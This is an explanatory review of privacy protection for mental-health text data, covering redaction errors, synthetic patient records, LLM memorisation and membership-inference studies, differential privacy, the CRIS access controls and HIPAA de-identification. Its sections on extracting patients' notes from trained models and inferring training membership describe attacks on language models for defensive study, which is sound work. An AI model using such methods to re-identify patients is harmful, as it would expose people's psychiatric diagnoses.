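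Redaction software can also remove text it should keep. If it mistakes "Hamilton" for a person, a note loses the name of a depression scale. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined how much such errors matter. They ran several programs on 204 referral letters to joint specialists and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. For each set, a computer scientist and a physician then reviewed 500 wrong redactions from each of three programs.

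On the letters, 89 of the 500 errors by the LLM Llama 3.3 changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 67 of those changes as severe. On the discharge summaries, 252 of its errors changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 195 of those changes as severe. Older software was not reliably safer. A program called Deidentify made 22 such changes on the letters but 444 on the summaries.

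These are shares of each program's errors, and some programs made many more errors than others. On the letters, Llama wrongly removed about 2,400 words or parts of words, and Deidentify about 18,500. If the reviewed samples were typical, Llama made about two clinically relevant changes per letter and Deidentify about four, even though a higher share of Llama's errors were clinically relevant.

An automatic check can miss details lost when a note is redacted or rewritten. Bao, Feng and Chester (2026) report in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* that replacing or redacting identifiers changed the accuracy of diagnosis coding by at most one percentage point. But Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that a note can lose its mention of a test result, a family circumstance or a job and still receive the same diagnosis code.

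Rewriting can introduce errors that are harder to notice than those from redaction, because it leaves no gap in the text. Lim and Kim warn that an LLM may turn a patient's belief that people are persecuting them into a belief that they have special powers, or add something resembling a hallucination. The rewritten history can read well yet support a different diagnosis. A researcher who has only the rewritten version cannot check it against the original, so the team that holds the original needs to have a clinician compare the two before release.

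## Synthetic patients and trained models

Researchers often call rewritten records synthetic. Mandal and colleagues describe synthetic data as data that mirror real data but do not belong to actual individuals. That description fits a patient whom a model has made up, but not a record that a model has written from one person's posts. Writing such a record resembles what *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) calls one-to-one rewriting, where each private text becomes exactly one synthetic text. If an LLM turns Nora's Reddit history into the record of a 34-year-old veterinary nurse whose insomnia began after a break-up, the facts in the record are still about Nora, even though every sentence is new.

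By a reasonable test, the record still concerns Nora if a reader could use it to learn something about her that they could not have learned if she had never posted.

Synthetic notes contain fewer identifiers when the model is given less of the original. In *Robust Privacy amidst Innovation with Large Language Models*, Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) took 9,817 de-identified discharge summaries, inserted made-up identifiers where the real ones had been removed, and had three LLMs write a new note from each. When the LLMs received the whole original, between 32% and 85% of the new notes contained geographic identifiers, depending on the model, and between 40% and 87% contained dates. When they received only key phrases, dates and names almost disappeared, but 23% to 30% of the notes still contained geographic identifiers. The models are old, and newer ones may follow privacy instructions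 better, but withholding the original dates prevents any model from copying them.

### PsyCoTalk's privacy claims

Wan and colleagues say in their ethics statement that PsyCoTalk involves no identifiable private data. They base this on several safeguards, each of which offers some protection.

The source posts carry only random identifiers, with no usernames, time stamps or locations, so a reader cannot look up an account name or compare posting times directly. But the example record still describes 28 months of symptoms and a sequence of treatments, and the post's author may have mentioned the same events in posts that still show their dates on Reddit.

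Rewording every post is probably the most effective protection, because a simple search for a quotation will not find the original. The released conversations are also in Chinese, so they cannot match an English post word for word. The language difference is less of an obstacle to an LLM that compares meanings, since details such as a job or a parent's illness remain after translation.

Invented life events could mislead someone trying to find the patient. According to the ethics statement, LLMs generated the personal histories and events entirely, but according to the method description, the histories include existing entries from the record. The invented details also vary between conversations, while the age, gender, diagnosis and occupation used to write them come directly from the record each time. Anyone who groups the six or so conversations based on one person can see which details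 stay the same.

Five psychiatrists reviewed random samples and confirmed that no record contained protected health information or disallowed content. They would probably have noticed a name or telephone number, but they couldn't know how many people fit a particular description. A sample can also miss rare problems. In a separate test of quality, the psychiatrists rated 50 of the 3,000 conversations. If ten of the 3,000 contained a revealing detail, a privacy check of that size would miss all ten about 85% of the time.

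Finally, users must sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone. This may restrain those who sign, but it does not make the records harder to recognise. According to the paper's reproducibility statement, all the datasets are publicly available in a repository, which is hard to reconcile with access by agreement only.

None of these measures removes a rare combination of true facts. The example record combines an age band, student status, two diagnoses, a hospital stay and a different psychiatric diagnosis for each parent. The candidate pool is also small, because the source collection is public and only 310 of its users had that pair of diagnoses. Suppose a quarter of them are female students in their early twenties, 5% have a mother with the first parental diagnosis and 2% have a father with the second. If these invented shares are independent, the expected number of matches is 310 × 0.25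 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.08, so the real author would almost certainly be the only match.

Wan and colleagues report no re-identification test. They could run one, since they hold the posts and know which user each record came from. Without it, nobody knows how many of the 502 people an attacker could identify, and only the precautions support the claim that the data are not identifiable.

### Patients with no individual source

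Some simulated patients are not based on real people. For *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 40 short clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety, with help from an expert in clinical psychology. Software used population statistics to choose characteristics such as gender, age group and type of occupation, and an LLM expanded each situation into a life history. Early in a conversation, the simulated client talks about poor sleep, but it mentions a childhood rejection only after the therapist has earned enough trust.

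An attacker cannot trace such a client to a patient because no such patient exists. Some risk remains if an expert borrows too much from a case they remember, or if the LLM reproduces a real person's story from its training data. Both risks are much smaller than the risk from writing a record based on one user's posts.

Other simulators fall between the two approaches. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes Patient-ψ, for which two clinical psychologists wrote 106 profiles by hand but drew on summarised therapy transcripts. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) builds its patients from real interview transcripts and PHQ-8 scores. In *MentalHospital* (2026), simulated patients score higher when they disclose more of the expected facts from a health record and invent fewer facts. That makes sense for testing a psychiatric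 interviewer, but a patient with a perfect score has disclosed everything in the record that the interviewer was meant to find.

When people with a background in psychology rated 20 conversations from each of four simulators, PatientAct scored highest for realism, averaging 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for Patient-ψ, the next best. It also resisted the therapist more believably. Simulated clients tend to confide too quickly and solve their problems within a session. These results suggest that a simulator can seem realistic without being based on a particular person.

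But the raters compared simulators with each other, not with real therapy. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared human, partly reconstructed and fully synthetic counselling conversations and concluded that synthetic ones miss the dynamics of human interaction. PatientAct's evaluation covered only single 15-turn sessions in English. Sabour and colleagues tested only depression and anxiety, and they warn that their profiles may under-represent how people outside Western cultures experience mental illness.

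Researchers can practise interviews on invented patients, but even well-written ones cannot be used to discover how real patients' language changes before a hospital admission. An invented history contains only patterns that its authors already knew or that the model generating it had already learned.

### When a model repeats its training text

A team that keeps its records private may still release a model trained on them. The model can then leak parts of those records by reproducing its training text, a problem called memorisation.

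*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on clinical notes. The researchers trained an LLM on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of US family practices. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, four of which were psychiatric. The researchers gave the model different facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note and checked whether the note revealed the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC for patients in the training data, counting only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question.

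| What the attacker knows | Depression | Anxiety | Post-traumatic stress disorder | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The same facts, plus name and some medication | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, clinician and place of the latest visit | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Someone with only public facts did no better than chance on average. The last row uses details that a relative could read in an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) copied from the patient's real notes. The copied passages came from an average of nearly three notes, so a reminder about one visit could expose what a doctor had written at another.

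The researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the training data, to test whether the model had memorized the notes or was inferring diagnoses from general patterns. When the model was given the appointment details, its average AUC across all six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data, but there was no difference when it was given public facts.

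When the model attributed bipolar disorder to a patient based on the appointment details, it was right every time. This result overstates the attack's accuracy, because about half the patients in the test had the diagnosis, compared with 4.3% in the training data. Of the copied text, 36% was harmless standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. The notes were also identifiable, so the attacker could start from a name. Ronaghi and colleagues present the result as proof that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

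At Yale, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who already has part of a record. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, they trained an LLM to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records and then had it continue text from them. Across 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, and the total counts identifiers, not patients.

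The researchers also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the source. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including family relationships, substance use and treatments. Removing listed identifiers before training would have left most of these details in. Stopping training early enough to limit memorisation would have reduced diagnostic accuracy, which kept improving until the seventh pass through the data. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth.

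*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing memorisation. The researchers generated 5,000 fictitious patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name. Some of these 100 appeared in the training data once and others up to 64 times. They then tested how readily a trained model would produce each patient's drug name.

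Removing names and addresses before training gave little protection, because the drug names stayed in. Plain paraphrasing also kept distinctive details, including the patient's name and address in the researchers' example. Having an LLM swap any detail rare enough to identify the patient for a plausible alternative worked better. When GPT-5.5 did this, the trained models resisted leaking the drug names even after training on 64 copies.

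This is encouraging, but a made-up drug is easy to recognise as unusual. Nora's age, job, night shifts and greyhounds are each ordinary, so an LLM that looks for rare details one at a time might keep them all.

### When taking part gives away the diagnosis

A model that never repeats a sentence can still reveal that someone's data helped to train it. This is membership inference. It works because a model usually finds text from its training data less surprising than similar text it has not seen. An attacker who already has the text can measure the surprise:

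surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the model's predicted probability for each one. A low score suggests the text was in the training data.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried this on Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 it had not trained on. The average surprise was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others, roughly the difference between choosing among seven equally likely tokens and among nine.

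Members and non-members overlapped so much that the attack's AUC was only 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members as members, the attack correctly identified 1.46% of members. Paraphrasing the questions and answers barely changed that rate (1.59%), so the attacker did not need the exact text. However, the attack required access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots do not show.

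Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for a model trained on coded hospital records. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, they found no statistically significant difference between the scores of members and non-members of the training data. They were more concerned about patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in that data. When they gave the model a patient's age and the rare code, it produced two worrying predictions, one of dependence on sedatives or similar drugs and one of a mild manic episode. They could not tell whether the model had memorized a patient's data or learned a general association.

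Other models leak far more. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for an established attack that uses only the most surprising tokens. With 1% of non-members wrongly flagged, the attack identified 2.4% of members when a small LLM had trained on one collection of health text, and 41.2% when the same LLM had trained on another. A weak attack result on one model is therefore poor evidence that another model is safe.

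These percentages matter more in psychiatry than in most fields. Membership in a general hospital's training data shows only that Nora was a patient there, but if everyone in the data was a psychiatric inpatient, it reveals that she was one too. The inference is weaker when the data includes volunteers without a diagnosis. In Birnbaum's study at Northwell, 153 of the 223 participants were patients, so knowing only that someone took part would imply a 69% chance that they had a psychiatric diagnosis. For a model trained on PsyCoTalk's records, membership would suggest only that the person had reported several psychiatric diagnoses on Reddit.

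Suppose an employer believes there is a 5% chance that Nora's notes are in a training set drawn entirely from psychiatric patients. A positive result from an attack like the one on Llemr would raise this to only 7%. A positive result from an attack that identifies 41.2% of members, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would raise it to 68%. The employer would still be wrong about a third of the time, but might act on the result anyway.

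*The Canary's Echo* (2025) showed that an attacker can sometimes infer from synthetic text alone whether a record was used to train the model, so keeping the model private does not rule out this attack. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that training examples can slightly change how often certain word sequences appear in the output.

Teams that release synthetic records often check them by measuring each one's distance from the closest real record. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) treats a distance near zero as a sign of a near copy. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) found that its synthetic notes were, on average, further from the training notes than real notes outside the training set were. The check is good at catching copies, but it can miss a record that differs from Nora's in twenty details and matches it in the three that identify her,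 because the average distance would not show the match.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the previous section applied to words, can also limit what a model learns from each training example. During ordinary training, the software works out how each example would change the model's internal numbers, then combines these changes. The private version first shrinks any change larger than a fixed size, so that no example can have an outsized influence. It then adds random noise to the total before it updates the model:

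private update = (sum of the limited changes + random noise) / number of examples

This restricts both forms of leakage. For membership inference, leaving aside a very small allowance for failure, the guarantee is:

share of members caught ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly accused

At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 in their main comparison, and their invented drug names remained hard to extract even when the training data contained many copies. This suggests that the noise can protect better in practice than the mathematical guarantee implies. But the privately trained models also learned less about medical records than most of the others.

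The limit also depends on what counts as one example. If each of Nora's posts is a separate example, the guarantee covers one post, but an attacker may look for her in all of them. Patients in the family-practice study averaged 14 notes each. The limits for separate notes add up, as those for words do, so ε = 8 per note becomes ε = 112 for a patient with 14 notes. To protect Nora as a person, the team has to limit the combined influence of all her posts and notes, which requires more noise or more patients.

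Mental-health researchers seldom have data from many patients. Mandal and colleagues point out that small mental-health datasets contain a higher share of rare cases, and some models are especially likely to reveal that these patients were in the training data. Private training adds noise, which is harder to average out when there are few patients. Even when it works, it protects only the model, and an insider can still read the original notes and posts on the team's servers.

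### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model without collecting everyone's records in one place. If three psychiatric hospitals want to train a model together, a central server sends each one a copy. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process. The hospitals never hand over their notes, so someone who breaks into the central server would not find their records there.

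But the changes to the model depend on the notes, and an attacker who intercepts them can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data. The hospitals can encrypt the changes so that the server can read only their total. The finished model may still memorise a note or reveal that a patient's notes were in the training data, just as if the hospitals had pooled their data. To reduce that risk, they also need to add differential privacy.

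Linked profiles are harder to train on without pooling data, because one person's data may be split between institutions. Three hospitals with different patients can each train on complete records, but Nora's posts might be at a university and her notes at a clinic. The two institutions could train a model without exchanging either, but they would first have to establish that both sets of data belong to her, and someone would still have to create and guard a linkage key.

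## Controlling who can use the data

Redaction, rewriting and added noise make text less useful to researchers. A team can instead leave Nora's words largely as she wrote them and restrict who sees them.

### Collecting and storing less

In *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017) advise researchers to decide on protections before they create any sensitive data, and to use stricter measures for riskier data. They write as practitioners who had worked on mental health and social media, not as ethicists.

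The simplest measure is to collect only what the study needs. A study of Nora's sleep might need only the times of her posts, and if the team never collects the text, nobody can steal it from them. But researchers often do not know in advance what they will need. The Penn models, for instance, learned from everything patients wrote, not only posts about health.

A team that has to collect the posts can still avoid passing them on. The Northwell researchers let only derived features, such as word counts, leave the hospital's server. Benton and colleagues similarly suggest sharing either a row of numbers for each person or the posts with every word replaced by a code. If "greyhound" always becomes the same code, other researchers can count how often Nora uses it, but they cannot search for her sentences. They also cannot use software that relies on the meanings of words, or prepare the text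 differently to check the original analysis. As with the Penn data, someone who has her original posts might still find her row.

Benton and colleagues also recommend storing sensitive labels, such as a diagnosis, separately from the posts. An anonymous code connects the two files, so someone who copies only the posts does not get the diagnoses. They suggest tighter restrictions when researchers link public posts to medical records. For the most sensitive data, they mention servers that are not connected to an outside network.

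### Who holds the linkage key

In a strict version of this separation, a third party holds only the linkage key. The university would send it Nora's Reddit username, the clinic would send her record number, and the third party would give both the code P-0417. Each would then replace its identifiers with that code and send its data to the researchers. The third party would never see Nora's posts or notes, and the researchers would never see her name. However, if the posts are word for word, a researcher could find her account with a search engine, without the key.

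A mental health trust in south London has run a less strict version since 2008. Its Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) lets researchers search a de-identified copy of the trust's psychiatric records, including clinicians' notes. Patients' records are included unless they opt out. The trust serves more than 1.2 million residents. *Reviewing a Decade of Research Into Suicide and Related Behaviour* (Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues, 2020) reports that 12 NHS trusts had adopted the system, covering over 2.6 million patients.

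South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) Operational Security model* (2024) sets out the rules. Software shortens each date of birth to the month and year and replaces the postcode with a small census area. In the notes, it masks names, addresses and telephone numbers, so that "Mr John Smith" becomes "Mr ZZZZZ ZZZZZ". Jobs are not on the list of details to mask, so both facts would remain in a note about a veterinary nurse with greyhounds.

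Each patient also gets a code. The table that links codes to patient numbers is in a separate database that researchers cannot open. The trust keeps this table so that nightly updates reach the right records and some approved projects can find patients again. For those projects, the CRIS administrator looks up the patients in batches, and the system logs which project each search was for.

This arrangement separates jobs within a single organisation. The trust's informatics teams, its technical support staff and some outside suppliers are exempt from the look-up rules in their daily work, although their contracts require them to protect the data. CRIS therefore protects well against a curious researcher, but less well against a dishonest insider.

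The same is true when the trust joins CRIS to outside data. The team that does this has linked psychiatric records to hospital admissions, deaths, school records and the census. Jewell's *The Clinical Data Linkage Service (CDLS)* calls the team a "trusted third party", but the trust's own information governance staff run the service jointly with the research centre. The service also stores the linked data and manages access to it.

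None of the completed linkages that Jewell lists involves social media. Health databases can be joined by NHS number, but Reddit accounts don't have one, so researchers who want to link them have to ask patients which accounts are theirs.

### When researchers need to reverse the codes

The 3S-YP study of self-harm, which recruited from the same trust, did ask participants for consent. It also shows why a project may need to keep a working key for re-identifying records. Bye and colleagues wanted to know whether participants had harmed themselves during the six-month study, so they searched CRIS for notes containing words related to self-harm. A keyword cannot show whether a clinician was recording new self-harm, past self-harm or none. The team therefore had the extracts re-identified, and trained researchers read the full entries in the trust's ordinary patient records. They recorded whether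 self-harm had occurred, when, and what kind.

The study did this only for the 95% of participants who had agreed to share their health records. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Social media, Smartphone use and Self-harm in Young People* shows that the project needed one CRIS approval to find and invite patients and another to extract their records. Under the CRIS rules, the administrator does these look-ups and does not show researchers which code belongs to which patient.

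That last rule probably gives patients little protection here. A researcher who has read a de-identified extract can recognise the same entry when reading it under the patient's name. The stronger protection is that these patients had agreed to let the researchers see their records. If the trust had destroyed the key, the researchers would have had to rely on keywords or software, and might have counted old injuries as new ones.

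### Review before access

An ethics committee usually reviews a project before any data are shared. In the United States, such a committee has at least five members, including one from outside the institution. Research on existing public data can qualify for an exemption from full review, but Benton and colleagues stress that researchers must apply for the exemption and cannot grant it to themselves. They also found little agreement about what qualifies. One anonymous reviewer of their paper thought that public posts might not be exempt if they came with account names, while another thought that research on public posts alone did not involve human subjects. Approval may therefore depend partly on which committee reviews the project.

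In CRIS, an oversight committee chaired by a patient or carer also reviews each project. Each project needs approval from both a patient representative and the trust's information governance lead, and members must withdraw from decisions about research in which they have a direct interest. The committee considers whether the project could benefit patients, who will supervise it, and whether someone could recognise a patient by accident, for instance because fewer than ten people fit the description or a newspaper has reported the case. Because of this risk of recognition, projects in which researchers extract facts from clinical notes by hand get an additional review.

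The committee also checks the audit trail to compare what researchers did with what they said they would do. CRIS records every search and export, so a search for one veterinary nurse admitted in March would stand out in a project about medication side effects, but not in one about health workers.

### What a promise not to re-identify achieves

Approved researchers then sign an agreement. Everyone who handles CRIS data needs a contract with the trust and recent training in information governance. King's College London staff with honorary contracts who break the trust's confidentiality rules face the same sanctions as its employees.

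Projects that send data to outside researchers have to rely more heavily on the agreement. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in Reddit posts, offers its data to named researchers at an identifiable institution. They must agree not to pass the data on, try to identify anyone or contact anyone. The organisers of the CLPsych workshops on computational linguistics and clinical psychology have also distributed Reddit posts under agreements. For *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (2024), one team stored the posts where only its members could reach them and used only LLMs it could download, so it never had to send a post to an AI company.

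Such a promise makes the limits clear to honest researchers and gives the data holder grounds to act against someone who ignores them. Requiring a named person at a known institution to make it also discourages people who would not want their employer to hear about a breach.

A data use agreement binds only the people who sign it, not a thief or a colleague who finds a copy of the data on a shared computer. Breaches are also hard to detect, because the data holder cannot see when a researcher recognises someone in a downloaded file or runs a matching program at home. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often recipients break these agreements or how often breaches are discovered. A project that has heard of no breaches therefore has little evidence that none has happened.

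### Bringing researchers to the data

A secure research environment reduces the need to trust researchers, because they work on the data holder's computers and cannot take the data away. In CRIS, for example, patient-level data stay inside the NHS trust's firewall by default, and researchers may not copy them to a memory stick, even an encrypted one. A project that needs to move records elsewhere, perhaps to link them to another organisation's data, needs separate approval.

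*Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first attempt to run a shared task on sensitive mental health data in a secure environment. A shared task is a contest in which teams build software for the same problem using the same data. In this one, CLPsych 2021, teams tried to predict suicide attempts from tweets.

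The tweets came from OurDataHelps, a website where people donate their social media data for mental health research and answer questions about their history. Some donors had survived a suicide attempt, and others gave the data of a relative who had died. The clinical information in each profile therefore came from a questionnaire, as in the ChatGPT study, not a medical record. The available data covered 3,631 people, of whom 1,613 had attempted suicide. Only 97 of those 1,613 had a dated attempt, the necessary personal details and tweets from the six months before the attempt. The organisers matched each of the 97 with a similar person who had not attempted suicide.

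The company that runs OurDataHelps removed identifying details and sent the data to NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago that has kept confidential data for government agencies since 2006. The company had to negotiate only with NORC, which then signed agreements with the teams using the data. Team members logged in to a remote desktop that had no internet connection, and they could not print or copy and paste between it and their own computers. NORC staff reviewed everything the teams wanted to bring in or take out.

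This setup blocks much of what an attacker needs. Account-matching software has to compare the profiles with a pool of candidates, and a team could not search the web or import a list of named people without NORC noticing. But team members could read the tweets, which had been public, so someone could remember a distinctive sentence and search for it on another computer. MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledge that users could still see private data, and each team had to agree not to try to identify anyone.

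Twenty-one teams signed up, but only five submitted results by the deadline. NORC handled each team as carefully as its government clients, so teams waited a long time for accounts and software approval. The organisers had installed more than 4,000 programming packages and tools in advance, but teams still needed others. Teams could not paste in their code, so some considered retyping it by hand. Support staff worked in a single US time zone, which made delays worse for teams on other continents.

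MacAvaney and colleagues do not say how many teams dropped out because of these delays, and some would probably have dropped out of an ordinary contest too. They blame the combination of slow checks and a short deadline, and suggest admitting teams gradually over a longer period. Several participants were still grateful to work with data they could not otherwise have used.

### Checking what leaves

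NIHR Maudsley BRC, the research centre that supports CRIS, allows only aggregated data to leave the firewall of South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust for publication. Under the trust's application guidance, researchers should not publish any count below ten.

A minimum count does not cover every risk. Suppose one published table shows 25 health workers admitted to the trust's wards in March, and another, which leaves out Nora's ward, shows 24. Both counts are allowed, but subtracting one from the other reveals that her ward admitted one health worker. Whoever checks the second table therefore has to compare it with the first.

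A trained model is harder to check than a table. It may contain passages from patients' notes, as in the experiments on memorisation, and nobody can find them by inspecting the model's internal numbers. A rule about small counts does not help, so the reviewer would need to either test whether the model leaks text or refuse to release the model.

### Releasing the data in tiers

A team can also publish the harmless parts of a project and restrict the rest. *MentalHospital* uses simulated patients built from 1,193 de-identified psychiatric records collected at six medical centres in three regions. Ethics boards waived the requirement for individual consent. A locally run LLM, rule-based software and experts removed or generalised identifying details inside secure hospital systems. The researchers plan to release the results as follows.

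| Access | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Software, instructions for the models, scoring rules, logs of model output, and the AI evaluators that score performance |
| Approved researchers only | De-identified cases and the facts used to check answers |
| No public release | Original records, detailed case narratives, and the evaluators' training data |

Making some items public and restricting others lets anyone inspect the scoring method without seeing a patient's record, which is a sensible compromise. But some public items could reveal restricted ones. In one test, the simulated patients disclosed about 89% of the expected facts, and the models being tested wrote clinical notes from these conversations. If the public logs include the notes or conversations, a reader could reconstruct much of a case without applying for access. The evaluators may also have memorised some of their training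 data, which came from conversations based on 200 cases. The researchers could reduce both risks by checking the logs and evaluators as carefully as the cases.

### Sharing post IDs instead of text

Researchers who use public posts often release only each post's ID and the label they gave it, so anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from the platform. *Beyond the Flag* releases its clinicians' ratings of suicide risk this way, partly to comply with Reddit's terms and partly because readers can trace word-for-word text to its author. *Like a Therapist, But Not* also presents the practice as a way to reduce the risk of re-identification.

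Its main advantage is that it excludes posts that have since been deleted, but only if people fetch the text from Reddit and not from an archive. *Like a Therapist, But Not* itself used posts collected through an archive, Arctic Shift.

If a post is still online, its ID identifies the author more easily than a quotation does. A reader has to search for a quotation and may not find it, but the ID leads straight to the post, which shows the username. A list of IDs and risk ratings is therefore not de-identified, because anyone who has it can look up the Reddit accounts of people a clinician has judged to be at risk of suicide.

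*Beyond the Flag* limits this danger by giving the IDs only to researchers who sign its agreement. Publishing IDs and labels openly protects people who delete their posts but exposes everyone else. Replacing the IDs with random codes would hide the accounts, but nobody else could fetch the text.

### Deleting the data

Deletion is the last safeguard, and it works best when there are few copies. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025) reports that, after CLPsych 2025, one team removed the posts from its university's secure computers as soon as it finished. The organisers would have had to trust the team to do this. In the 2021 contest, the only working copy was on NORC's system, so NORC could end a team's access itself.

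CRIS can remove a patient centrally in much the same way. If Nora opted out, the software would exclude her record each time it updated the database. Researchers may not study the characteristics of people who have opted out through the national scheme, so they could not use her refusal as data either. But if a project had already saved an extract containing her details, someone would have to delete them from that file too.

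Researchers who collect public posts cannot offer people a way to opt out unless those who wrote the posts know about the study. Benton and colleagues propose that a research group describe its data on its website and let people opt out by sending in their account names. This takes little effort and is better than nothing, but few people will look for a website about a study they have never heard of.

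### What restricted access costs

Access controls take time, and small research groups have the least to spare. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2024) estimates that approval for a CRIS project takes about four weeks, or longer if the committee has questions. Researchers also need contracts, and South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust requires a stronger contract for linked hospital statistics than for some other data. A large university near the trust can handle this work more easily than two researchers abroad. But a secure environment can help groups that lack equipment. The CLPsych 2021 teams used computing time donated by Amazon, and some said they appreciated having plenty of it.

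Restrictions also make results harder to check. An earlier study by Coppersmith and others, which combined OurDataHelps data with posts by people who had publicly described a suicide attempt, reported an AUC of 0.93 for predictions from six months of tweets. The best entry in the 2021 contest reached 0.84. The earlier result may have been too optimistic, but that study had data on 418 people who had attempted suicide, compared with 97 in the contest. The contest's test set contained only 30 people, so a few different predictions could have changed the ranking. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two results directly. An independent team would need access to the original data to determine whether the earlier result was too optimistic.

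The copies of CRIS at other trusts offer a partial solution. A team in south London could send its software to a second trust, whose researchers could run it on their own patients' records without either trust releasing any. This would test whether a finding holds elsewhere, which is often more useful than repeating the same calculation. It would be much harder with linked profiles, because the second trust would first have to recruit patients willing to share their posts.

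## What the law requires

A research team can choose many of these controls, but the law sets a minimum. That minimum often differs between the two halves of a linked profile, and it varies by country. Nora lives in Leeds, so British law would govern her profile. Comparing the same project in Seattle and Rotterdam makes the differences easier to see.

### Clinic notes under HIPAA

Nora's clinic notes in Seattle fall under HIPAA, which applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their billing data, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. It protects information they hold that could identify a person and concerns that person's health, care or payment for care. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that names and numbers in a phone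 book are not protected, but the same details in a list of a clinic's patients are.

The clinic can give Nora's notes to researchers if she signs an authorisation. If the researchers work outside any organisation bound by HIPAA, the law generally stops protecting their copy, and the form has to warn her of that. The clinic can also share the notes without asking her if it first de-identifies them by either of the two methods HIPAA allows. HIPAA then no longer protects the notes, and the clinic does not have to ask the recipient to promise not to re-identify anyone. HHS says both methods leave a very small risk of re-identification.

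### Removing 18 identifiers

The simpler method is Safe Harbor, in which the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists them in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

The same regulation allows researchers to use a more detailed version, called a limited data set. It still counts as protected health information, and its recipients must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the people in it. They may use it only for research, public health or running health services. The two sets of rules apply to Nora's profile roughly as follows.

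| Detail in the profile | Safe Harbor | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Name, record number and links to posts | Remove | Remove |
| Reddit username | Remove, as a unique code | Unclear, because the list has account numbers but not usernames |
| Date of admission | Keep only the year | Keep |
| City | Remove | Keep |
| Age | Keep | Keep |
| Job, greyhounds and break-up | Keep, unless the clinic knows they could identify her | Keep |

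A study that needs exact admission dates could therefore use a limited data set.

The last of the 18 items is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". One of HHS's examples is a record that lists the patient's job as president of the state university. Nora's job is much less distinctive, so it can probably stay. A post quoted word for word is harder to classify, because it may contain nothing on the list, yet a search for it can lead to a single Reddit account.

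Safe Harbor also requires that the clinic have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone, which HHS defines as clear and direct knowledge. A clinic has such knowledge if it knows that newspapers reported a patient's unusually large multiple birth, or that the researcher who will receive the data could recognise a relative in it. Having read studies about re-identification does not count as actual knowledge. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple to follow, and it does not expect a clinic to assume that every recipient has the skills described in those studies.

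The actual-knowledge rule can discourage clinics from testing their own data. Suppose a clinic tests its redacted notes with an LLM, and the LLM correctly names Nora. The clinic now has actual knowledge and cannot release her note as it stands, though a clinic that never ran the test could lawfully release an identical note. A team that wants to measure its own re-identification risk, as researchers who hold linkage keys could, may therefore prefer to have an expert assess the data.

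### Asking an expert

HIPAA's other method requires someone with suitable statistical experience to determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree.

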